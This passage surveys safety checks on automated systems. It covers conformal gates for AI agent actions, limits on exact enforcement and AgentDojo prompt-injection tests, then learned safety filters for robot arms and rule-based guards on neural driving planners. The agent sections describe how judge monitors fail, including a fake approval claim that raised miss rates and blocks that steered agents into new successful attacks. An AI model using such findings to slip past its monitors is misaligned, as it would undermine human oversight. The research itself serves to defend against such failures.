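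In the earlier example, 2% of the actions were dangerous and most blocks were mistakes. The share of mistaken blocks grows as dangerous actions become rarer. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the check has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%. It blocks 9 of the dangerous actions and misses one, and it also blocks about 100 of the 9,990 acceptable actions. Only about one in twelve blocks is correct. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

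Overall accuracy is also misleading because unsafe cases are rare. On a benchmark of phone tasks, Feng and colleagues tested a prompted model that was right in 86.9% of cases, mostly because it labeled nearly everything safe. It caught only 28.6% of the unsafe cases. Their own system caught 76.5% but also flagged 53.9% of the safe cases.

### What a conformal certificate guarantees

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold with a guarantee. In Ray's version, an engineer collects $n$ dangerous actions, scores them with the model and picks a target miss rate $\delta$. The threshold is the $\lfloor (n+1)\delta\rfloor$-th lowest score, and the gate blocks every action that scores at or above it.

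With 99 dangerous examples and a target miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new dangerous action gets through only if it scores below that, which would make its score one of the ten lowest of all 100. If the new action is exchangeable with the examples, meaning that the order in which they arrive carries no information, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 10%.

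The argument holds however poor the model is, so a useless model can receive the same certificate by blocking almost everything. With fewer than 19 dangerous examples and a target of 5%, the formula gives place zero, and the gate has to block every action. Ray tested 23 judge models on a set with 35 dangerous instructions, using half of them for calibration at a time. At a 5% target, all 23 thresholds blocked everything. At 10%, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 missed 1% of dangerous instructions but blocked 78% of acceptable ones.

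The guarantee also holds only on average. The general theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) averages the loss over the random choice of calibration data as well as the new case, so an organisation with an unlucky set of examples can end up with a threshold whose risk exceeds the target. Long tasks make the target harder to meet. To keep the risk of any miss in a 20-step task below 10%, Ray's basic method divides the 10% across the steps, which gives a target of 0.5% per step and requires at least 199 dangerous examples. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this division but requires whole tasks to be exchangeable.

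Certificates also differ in which actions they measure risk over. Feng and colleagues set a budget for harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions. In the example with 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, a budget of 1% would let the agent run all 10, because they make up only 0.1% of the total. Ray's target avoids this problem because it applies only to the dangerous actions. Risk can be diluted in a similar way within a single action. In a payment, errors in the account number may barely change the overall error rate when there are many harmless fields, so *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) calibrates each type of field separately.

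Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail after deployment, when the agent receives new tools or new kinds of work. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, moved calibrated thresholds from one dataset to another for language models that extract information and answer questions. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. The transfers were hard because the models' error rates on the new data started above the target. A method that kept adjusting the threshold also failed in 14 transfers, partly because such a method learns only from the outputs it lets through. An agent's gate has the same problem, because nobody finds out what a blocked action would have done.

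*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) points out that online methods of this kind limit only the long-run average. An attacker can also deliberately break the assumption. Ray found that adding a misleading claim of approval to the text raised the miss rate of most of the judge models tested.

### What a gate can enforce exactly

Some policies can be enforced exactly, without statistics. Ray considers a gate that checks each action before it runs and cannot undo it afterwards. Enforcement is exact if the gate never permits a violation and never interferes with a run that complies. Ray proves that a deterministic gate can achieve this only if every violation becomes definite at a particular step and the gate can recognise that step from the earlier actions and the facts available to it.

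The daily transfer cap from the earlier example and a ban on sending messages after the user has revoked access both meet both conditions. The rule "every payment is later confirmed" does not, because an unconfirmed payment might still be confirmed later. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the money has already been sent, but if the gate blocks it, it may stop a run that would have complied. A system that could hold payments until they were confirmed could enforce the rule, but many actions can't wait.

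*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) uses the theory of computation to show that no algorithm can determine from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will ever perform a harmful action. A monitor can still enforce a ban on harmful actions exactly by refusing each one as the program runs, provided that people have listed the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop every one. This doesn't help when the harm is in the content, as when an agent writes a dangerous script to an ordinary file. The theorems rule out perfect enforcement of policies that depend on content, but they set no minimum for the average error, so a learned check can still be accurate in everyday use.

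Ray shows that if a language for written rules includes two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no algorithm can always determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything. A more restricted language, in which counters only go up and rules compare them with fixed numbers, avoids this problem and still covers caps and quotas.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

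The Neyman-Pearson result assumes that an agent proposes the same actions whatever the gate does, but an agent that receives a refusal usually tries something else. Ray describes two imaginary agents that behave identically when nothing stops them and receive identical scores. After a block, one finishes safely and the other may propose a new violation. Recordings of unblocked runs don't differ between the two, so nobody can determine from them how much blocking each agent requires.

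A gate can block fewer acceptable proposals under the same risk limit if it takes its earlier decisions into account. Ray calculated the best gates for a small two-step model in which the agent retries after a block. With a 5% limit on risk, a gate with a full memory of the run blocked 0.55 acceptable proposals on average, compared with 1.14 for a gate with a fixed threshold.

Ray also tested the gates with a real agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain prompt injections. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen, and it ran 949 episodes in each condition. The two gates used different thresholds as well as different models, so the results don't isolate the effect of model size.

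| | No gate | Gate with 7B judge | Gate with 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks by blocking most of the agent's work. In the benchmark's simulated office workspace, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. With the lighter gate, successful attacks fell from 45 to 30, a difference that could be due to chance.

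Another rerun compared the same 389 combinations of task and attack with and without each gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent and 5 succeeded only when it was present. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Some of these differences may be noise between runs, but Ray also attributes new successful attacks to blocks that changed what the agent did next. A test on recordings of the unprotected agent could have counted the 29 attacks as stopped by the lighter gate, but the other 22 would not have appeared in those recordings.

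## What can learned filters catch in robots that written limits miss?

### The written limit in factories

Where people and robot arms share a workspace, a common written limit is speed and separation monitoring, which requires the robot to stay far enough from the nearest person to stop before the two can touch. ISO, the international standards organisation, set out the rule in its 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated that specification.

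The rule adds up everything that can shrink the gap before the robot stands still. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, give the required distance as

$$S_p=\underbrace{v_h(T_r+T_s)}_{S_h}+\underbrace{v_r T_r}_{S_r}+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

The first term, $S_h$, is how far a person travels at speed $v_h$ while the robot reacts (for a time $T_r$) and stops (for a time $T_s$). $S_r$ is how far the robot travels at speed $v_r$ before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is how far it travels while braking. $C$ allows for a person reaching into the monitored area before the sensor detects them. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ cover errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

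Zhang and colleagues assume a top speed of 0.8 metres per second for the person and 0.3 for the robot. Suppose also that the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and that the last three terms total 15 centimetres. The table compares this robot with one that moves at 1 metre per second.

| | Robot at 0.3 m/s | Robot at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach, $S_h$ | 32 cm | 88 cm |
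| Robot's travel while reacting, $S_r$ | 3 cm | 10 cm |
| Robot's travel while braking, $S_s$ | 4.5 cm | 50 cm |
| Reach and measurement margins | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| Required distance, $S_p$ | 54.5 cm | 163 cm |

The faster robot needs a full second to brake, and the person can keep walking towards it the whole time.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes how a working cell applies the rule. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops if someone enters the inner field and runs at full speed if the outer one is clear. Between the two boundaries, its speed rises in proportion to the person's distance. ISO/TS 15066 also has a rule for robots that may touch people, which limits the energy of a contact according to the body part touched. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning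 for Collaborative Applications* (2025) points out that both rules work by capping the robot's speed.

An engineer can measure or bound every term in the formula. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, standards for safety-related control systems require validated, worst-case figures for sensing and processing times. Such cautious assumptions reduce productivity. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute some unnecessary stops to the assumption that people move at a constant speed. They wrote a control barrier function that also uses the person's acceleration. In tests that included a real robot arm, the better of their two versions followed the rule and kept throughput high, so a written limit can be made less cautious without learning.

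### Harms outside the formula

The formula uses only positions, speeds and times, so it covers only one harm, a moving robot hitting a person. A robot alone in a kitchen could knock over every glass without breaking the rule. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the standard also excludes consumer products for the home and service robots that interact with the public.

People can write further rules for some of these harms, such as a speed limit for a robot carrying an open cup, but other harms are much harder to write rules for. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses the example of a robot picking up an open bag of Skittles. Whether the sweets fall out depends on where they lie inside the bag, how the bag folds and how fast the gripper moves. The robot can't observe where the sweets lie, and nobody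 has a convenient formula for how the bag folds. But anyone can recognise a spill in a photograph, so people can label failures like this even when they can't write a rule for them.

Learning has a less obvious advantage in preventing collisions, where a written rule is available. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) compared a learned safety critic with the dynamic window approach, a geometric rule for avoiding obstacles, in simulated mazes. The written rule had slightly fewer collisions on average, but more runs reached the goal without any collision when the critic was used. On a simulated robot arm, the critic and its corrections reduced the share of runs with a collision from 70% to zero, and runs took 11% more steps. That test did not include a written rule for comparison and used a single trained model. In both tests, the critic relied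 on distances to obstacles supplied by the simulator, which a written rule could also have used.

### How a latent safety filter works

The filter that Nakamura and colleagues built for such harms has four parts.

A world model is a neural network that predicts what the robot's actions will lead to. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called a latent, and a second network predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. The world model learns from recordings of the robot at work, which must include some failures.

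The second part is a classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on images labelled safe or failed, that gives a latent $z$ a negative score if $z$ shows a failure. It detects only failures that have already happened, such as sweets on the table.

The third part is a value function like ReGuard's, which estimates from the latent whether the robot can still avoid failure:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

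Here $z'$ is the latent that the world model predicts after action $a$. Suppose the current image shows no spill and scores 0.5, and the robot has three actions, which lead to latents with values of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. Even the best action leads to failure, so the current value is −0.1 although nothing has spilled yet. An exact calculation is infeasible because one of the latents contained 544 numbers, so the value function learns an approximation by trial and error on the world model's predictions. The robot does not have to spill anything more during this training.

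The last part is a backup policy, which learns alongside the value function to pick the action with the highest value. Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent. If that latent's value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. In theory the threshold could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 or 0.4 with the robot arms to allow for errors and delays.

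In one recording, a simulated arm knocked over two blocks. The classifier marked only the final image, at step 28, as a failure, but the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

### Tests in simulation and on a real arm

Nakamura and colleagues measured how much the filter loses by working from images, using a simple task in which a simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle. One filter received camera images and the car's heading, and another received the car's true position, the exact equations of motion and the exact definition of failure. Both learned their value functions with the same method. The researchers compared each filter's judgements with a precise numerical solution.

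The image-based filter performed almost as well as the one that used the true state, with F1 scores of 0.984 and 0.987. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. From 250 starting positions where a crash was avoidable, the backup policies kept the car safe in 240 and 246 cases, respectively. The image-based filter wrongly judged 0.3% of all states safe, compared with 1.1% for the true-state filter, but it also made more false alarms. The conditions were favourable because the training data, from 2,000 random drives, covered the area well. When the researchers removed right turns from the data, the filter judged a crash unavoidable in states where only a right turn could have prevented it.

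The next task was to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a rule against contact would have been wrong. The researchers also tested a failure-probability critic, like the one in *Learning to be Safe*, with the same world model and classifier. Each method ran 50 times:

| | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
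|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Failure-probability critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Failure-probability critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

With the latent filter, the number of runs with a toppled block fell from 18 to 10, a difference small enough that chance may explain part of it. Halving the critic's threshold had a clearer effect, preventing only three more failures while stopping the arm from finishing most of its tasks.

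For the Skittles test, the team recorded 1,300 runs on a real arm. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag safely in 150, and spilled sweets in 150. The team then deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations with a bag sealed on the inside, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. Without the filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, and only a single sweet fell out in three of those. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in total both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The filter also stopped a person steering the arm by remote control from jerking the bag upwards.

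The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar but that the world model had not learned how they move. The team replayed one unsafe recording in each condition, so the results don't show how often the filter works or fails.

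### When the world model is wrong

Even a perfectly computed value function is only as good as the world model's predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car driving into a forbidden area that the training data never covered. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere on the map, so a value function trained on such predictions would rate the drive as safe.

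Their remedy, UNISafe, adds several networks that each predict the next latent. If their predictions differ by more than a threshold, the filter treats the step as a failure, and the value function learns to avoid it. The measure distinguishes disagreement caused by missing data from the task's ordinary randomness. The researchers set the threshold by conformal calibration on held-out recordings of familiar situations. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms in those situations but doesn't ensure that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones.

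UNISafe was tested on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 random starts. Without a filter, 41% of runs failed. A plain latent filter reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%. UNISafe replaced about 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the plain filter, and 8% of its runs ended without either success or failure, up from 1%. Another test replayed 50 recordings of collapsing Jenga towers on a real arm, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the plain filter did.

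Several networks can also agree on the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery zone to a simulated track, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks in UNISafe still agreed, and their uncertainty score stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. At each step, their filter compares the latent that the world model predicted with the one that the encoder computes from the new camera image. Recent errors determine a radius $q$ around the next prediction $\hat z$, and the filter uses the lowest value within that radius:

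$$\bar V=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le q}V(z)$$

When the predictions are accurate, the radius shrinks and the filter behaves almost normally. After large errors, the radius grows, up to a fixed maximum, and the backup policy takes over sooner. On the slippery track, this made the car turn away in time.

The hardware test used an arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recordings of successful and failed attempts with four filters, in 480 runs total. Under familiar conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the dustpan, the plain latent filter prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, about two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

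In a simulation where an arm had to carry a globe past a vase, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate after the researchers disturbed the world model's timing, but it often treated the situation as unfamiliar and stalled. The new filter had more failures than UNISafe but completed more tasks. Its main weakness is that it can respond only after observing an error, which may be too late if the first error is the accident. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error will exceed the radius, but this does not limit how often the robot will fail.

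### Hazards the camera does not show

Comparing predictions with images helps only if the images contain the relevant facts. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two ways the images may fall short. In an estimation gap, the sensors don't reveal whether the robot is already violating the limit. In a prediction gap, the sensors reveal a failure once it happens but give too little warning.

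To create an estimation gap, the team had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. A filter trained with colour and infrared cameras lifted it in all 20 trials, but one trained with only a colour camera failed to lift it in 85% of trials. Ordinary accuracy reflected little of this problem, since a simple classifier was right 87% of the time on colour images and 97% on infrared. The team also estimated that the colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty about safety, while the infrared images removed 80%.

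To fix this, the team used infrared images during training only. The world model received colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared ones, and so learned that lifting the pan cools the wax. With only the colour camera at run time, the new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still couldn't measure the wax's temperature, so it acted earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera.

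The prediction gap appeared in a test with an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show spilled grains but not whether the bottle was full. The arm tilted a full bottle 50 times. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had put the probability of a spill below 20%. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once.

Kim and colleagues then used conformal calibration to choose thresholds that would let through about 12% of spills. Each filter had 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one:

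| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated threshold for the spill probability | 2% | 24% |
| Full bottle: spills allowed | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: harmless pours allowed | 18% | 60% |

Calibration brought both filters close to the target. The camera-only filter achieved this by stopping most movements whether or not the bottle contained rice.

### Measuring excess caution

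A filter can be too cautious even when the camera shows everything it needs, because the encoder may discard relevant details. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) proposed a way to measure this. The method sorts recorded actions into cells of similar latents and similar actions. If a cell contains both safe and dangerous actions, a filter that makes one decision per cell can't block the dangerous ones without also blocking the safe ones. The overlap is the share of safe actions in these mixed cells.

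Suppose that three cells contain 50, 30 and 20 safe actions, and that the last two also contain a few dangerous ones. The overlap is then 50%, because those two cells hold half of the safe actions. Mootz and colleagues prove that any filter that allows or refuses whole cells must refuse at least that share of the safe actions to block every recorded dangerous one. A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap describes the latent and doesn't set a minimum refusal rate for every filter.

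The test used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze, with a block that appeared in the camera images but not in the data on the ball's position and speed. The researchers compared three filter designs. One put a safety classifier on top of an ordinary world model. Another added the safety labels to the world model's own training. The last left the world model unchanged and trained a separate encoder on the safety labels. They calibrated every filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

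| | Ordinary world model | World model trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, overall | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, where the block was the cause | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but nearly half of all episodes ended with it hitting a wall or the block, compared with 7% when using the separate encoder.

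The ordinary world model had discarded almost all information about the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model treated both scenes alike in every pair, while the one with the separate encoder judged both correctly in 86% of pairs. The filter on the ordinary world model still met its target of a 2% overall miss rate, because most dangers came from walls, which it could handle. An engineer who checked only that rate would not have noticed that the filter missed about one in seven of the dangers the block caused.

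These results come from one maze and one world model, and the separate encoder allowed slightly more wall contacts than the other two designs. Because the encoder reads the same images as the world model, it can recover details that the world model discarded, but not facts that the camera never recorded, such as the temperature of the wax.

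## Do written rules still help when a neural network drives the car?

Rules are easier to write for driving than for kitchen work, because traffic law and the physics of braking already describe many of the dangers. Even so, many developers train end-to-end driving models, which are neural networks that turn data from cameras and other sensors directly into a planned path or a driving command. These networks learn from recorded driving, and one with a high average score can still run a red light. In simulations published in 2026, written checks on such networks prevented many crashes, but they could slow the cars down and helped only when the car had detected the danger.

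### The safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules from Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* because they thought test driving alone could not demonstrate safety. They want automated cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, who have about one fatal accident per million hours. Testing for that would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles. Even then, a car that caused one fatal accident per billion hours would have about a 37% chance of completing the test without one. Any change to the planning software would mean repeating the test.

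RSS begins with five principles: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. Engineers turn these into a separate rule for each traffic situation. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains that each rule combines a condition the car can check from current measurements with a manoeuvre, called the proper response, that avoids a collision if the car starts it while the condition still holds.

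For two cars in one lane, the condition is that the gap between them exceeds

$$d=\underbrace{\rho\,\frac{v_r+w}{2}}_{\text{rear car responds}}+\underbrace{\frac{w^2}{2b_r}}_{\text{rear car brakes}}-\underbrace{\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}}_{\text{front car brakes}},\qquad w=v_r+a\rho$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. If $d$ is negative, any gap is enough. The formula describes a worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_f$, while the rear car accelerates at $a$ for the whole response time and reaches speed $w$. The rear car then makes the proper response, which is to brake at the gentler rate $b_r$.

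Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The required gap then depends on the braking rate that engineers assume for the rear car:

| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel while responding | 10.3 m | 10.3 m |
| Rear car's travel while braking | 55.1 m | 36.8 m |
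| Front car's travel while braking | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Required gap | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |

Hasuo proves that the rear car cannot hit the front car if the rear car has this gap and carries out the proper response. Whatever the two speeds, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so if the cars are apart at both moments, they never touch. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions between cars in the same lane, and a method for turning the verified model into Python code without losing the guarantee.

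The proof holds for both columns of the table, so engineers can't use it to choose which braking rate to assume. If they assume 6 m/s² but worn tyres allow only 4, a car that has kept the 22-metre gap would, in the worst case, hit the stopped car at about 44 km/h. Assuming 4 m/s² avoids this but nearly doubles the gap, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. They leave the values to discussions with regulators. *VLM-CASE* (2026) instead adjusts the assumed braking rate to the road surface and adds distance when visibility is poor.

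The guarantee also depends on other drivers. If the front car hit a fallen tree and stopped dead, it would not travel the 25 metres it was supposed to cover while braking, and the rear car would need a gap of 65 metres at the gentler braking rate. No car can avoid every collision that other drivers cause, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for rules that prevent accidents if everyone follows them and ensure that a car following them never causes an accident, even if others break them.

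Proving that a neural network obeys these rules is hard, so Hasuo recommends leaving the network unverified and adding two simpler parts, a decision module and a basic controller. Engineers call this a simplex architecture. The network drives while the RSS condition holds. When the car is about to violate the condition, the decision module hands control to the basic controller, which carries out the proper response. The network can resume once the condition is restored. The guarantee depends on the two simpler parts and on correct measurements of positions and speeds, and it covers only situations for which someone has written a rule. Hasuo expects a complete set of rules to take enormous effort, because there are so many driving situations and each rule needs its own proof.

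### Five rules on a trained network

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, tested how much a few such rules add to a trained driving network. They attached five rules to TransFuser v6 without changing the network, which had learned to drive by imitation from camera, lidar and radar data. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed.

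The guard gets most of its information about the scene from the network. While computing a command, the network produces a list of detected objects, an overhead map of the scene and the points along the car's planned path. The guard combines these with radar measurements. For the obstacle rule, it draws a corridor around the planned path and ignores everything outside it, so a car parked at the kerb doesn't trigger the brakes. If the planned path bends around an obstacle, the corridor narrows to let the car pass. Radar can trigger the rule even for objects the network has no category for, such as animals or debris.

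Each rule then sets a limit on one control. The guard combines throttle and brake into a single number $u$, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle. For a red light at distance $d$, it first calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop, and then compares this with the current speed $v$:

$$v_{\text{stop}}=\sqrt{2\,a_{\text{brake}}\,d},\qquad u\le\frac{v_{\text{stop}}-v}{v_{\text{comfort}}}$$

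The constant $v_{\text{comfort}}$ converts a difference in speed into a control setting. Suppose the stop line is 12.5 metres away, the assumed braking is 4 m/s² and the constant is 5 m/s. The car could stop in time from 10 m/s but is travelling at 12 m/s, so $u$ can be at most −0.4. The guard would therefore replace a proposed throttle of 0.3 with 40% braking, but would leave a proposed 60% braking unchanged. The limit is weaker when the network is less confident that the light is red.

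The guard executes the permitted command closest to the network's proposal, using the projection described earlier. Each rule limits either $u$ or the steering, so the guard cuts any control that exceeds its limit back to that limit.

The main test was Fail2Drive, a simulator benchmark with 100 pairs of short routes. The two routes in each pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and layouts familiar from training and the other uses unfamiliar ones. The success rate is the share of routes the car completes cleanly. The driving score measures progress along the route, with a deduction for each violation.

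| | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

On unfamiliar routes, the guard raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points, a relative gain of 15%. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also report fewer collisions of every type. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, with fixed parts of the scene from 15.0% to 7.7%, and with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%, a difference of only a handful of runs. The unguarded scores in the table come from the benchmark's public leaderboard and the guarded ones from the team's own runs, so part of the difference could be variation between runs.

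The driving score hardly changed because the guard replaced crashes with delays. The share of routes with a penalty for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues consider it a flaw in the benchmark that the driving score treats a crash and a stalled car much alike. Their criticism is reasonable, although a car that stops in a live lane can also cause harm.

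The rules also made the network do worse in traffic it already handled well. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of scenarios familiar to the network, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%, so failures rose from about one route in 100 to one in 20. A real car drives mostly in familiar traffic, and these two benchmarks don't show whether the guard would help overall.

Radar helped when the network misinterpreted the scene. In one run, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated towards it, but the radar detected a solid object and the guard intervened. But radar can't tell whether a traffic light is red, so the red-light rule depends entirely on the network to recognise it. The obstacle rule also uses the network's planned path to decide which obstacles matter. The team calls the corrections safe by construction as long as the perception system detects the hazard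 correctly, but did not measure how often it does.

### Letting a written planner drive

A guard that can only restrict commands can't find a better route. When the network in the Fail2Drive test planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard stopped the car and the run timed out. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) replaced the learned planner with hand-written ones.

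Look built sixteen textbook planners by combining four ways of choosing a path with four ways of choosing how to drive along it. The best performer on the most realistic benchmark starts with hybrid A*, which searches for a path that avoids stationary obstacles and fits the car's turning circle. An optimisation step then adjusts the steering and speed, checking the car's planned position against every other vehicle's predicted position at each moment. People wrote the cost terms and the collision test, and an automatic search tuned the weights.

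The benchmark, HUGSIM, generates realistic camera images from recordings of real drives and adds other cars. All the planners received the same information from UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023, so differences in driving came from the planners. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100 over 436 scenarios. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher and seven scored lower, and the best reached 41.8. The gain depended on what the added car did (the margins are one standard error):

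| Added car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 26.6 | 45.4 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Comes towards the car | 12.5 | 30.3 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crosses its path | 22.0 | 37.1 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Drives in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Steers at the car | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

The textbook planner treats most standing cars as obstacles and drives around them. It hit the standing car in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's planner hit it in 31. The written collision test can only be as accurate as the predictions it receives, and UniAD's predictions do not anticipate a car that suddenly turns to ram the planner's car. In scenarios with such a car, avoiding a crash depended mostly on timing, and the slower textbook planner was sometimes still in the way when UniAD's planner had already passed.

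Look also used the swap to find out which part of UniAD caused its collisions. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route with the same information, so the learned planner caused the collision. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause could be either faulty perception or a situation neither planner could handle.

These results don't show that written planners beat learned ones in general. On the same scenarios, a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9, slightly more than the best textbook planner. HUGSIM also has no penalty for driving in the oncoming lane, which favours a planner that swerves around obstacles. Another benchmark, nuPlan, gives planners the true positions of all objects. On its standard test, the best textbook planner scored 90.0 and a learned one, Diffusion Planner, scored 89.9. Adding a refinement step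 that uses written rules raised Diffusion Planner's score to 94.3 on that test, and from 69.2 to 82.0 on a harder set of scenarios.

Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, kept the learned planner but made it choose among several paths. Their system slightly varies the direction, speed and position of the network's top-ranked path, and adds the second- and third-ranked paths. It scores all of these against the map and the predicted movements of other road users, and picks the safest. They also retrained the network with penalties for leaving the road, getting too close to others and moving jerkily. On a benchmark of 12,146 recorded scenes, the number of catastrophic plans, such as those that caused a collision or left the road, fell from 653 to 340.

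Most of that improvement came from staying on the road. The number of plans that left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while the benchmark's collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. The system can look up the edge of the road on a map, but to avoid a collision it has to predict what other road users will do. Sural and Rajkumar report only the combined effect of the retraining and the path selection, so it is unknown how much the check during driving contributed.

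### What NVIDIA and Waymo describe

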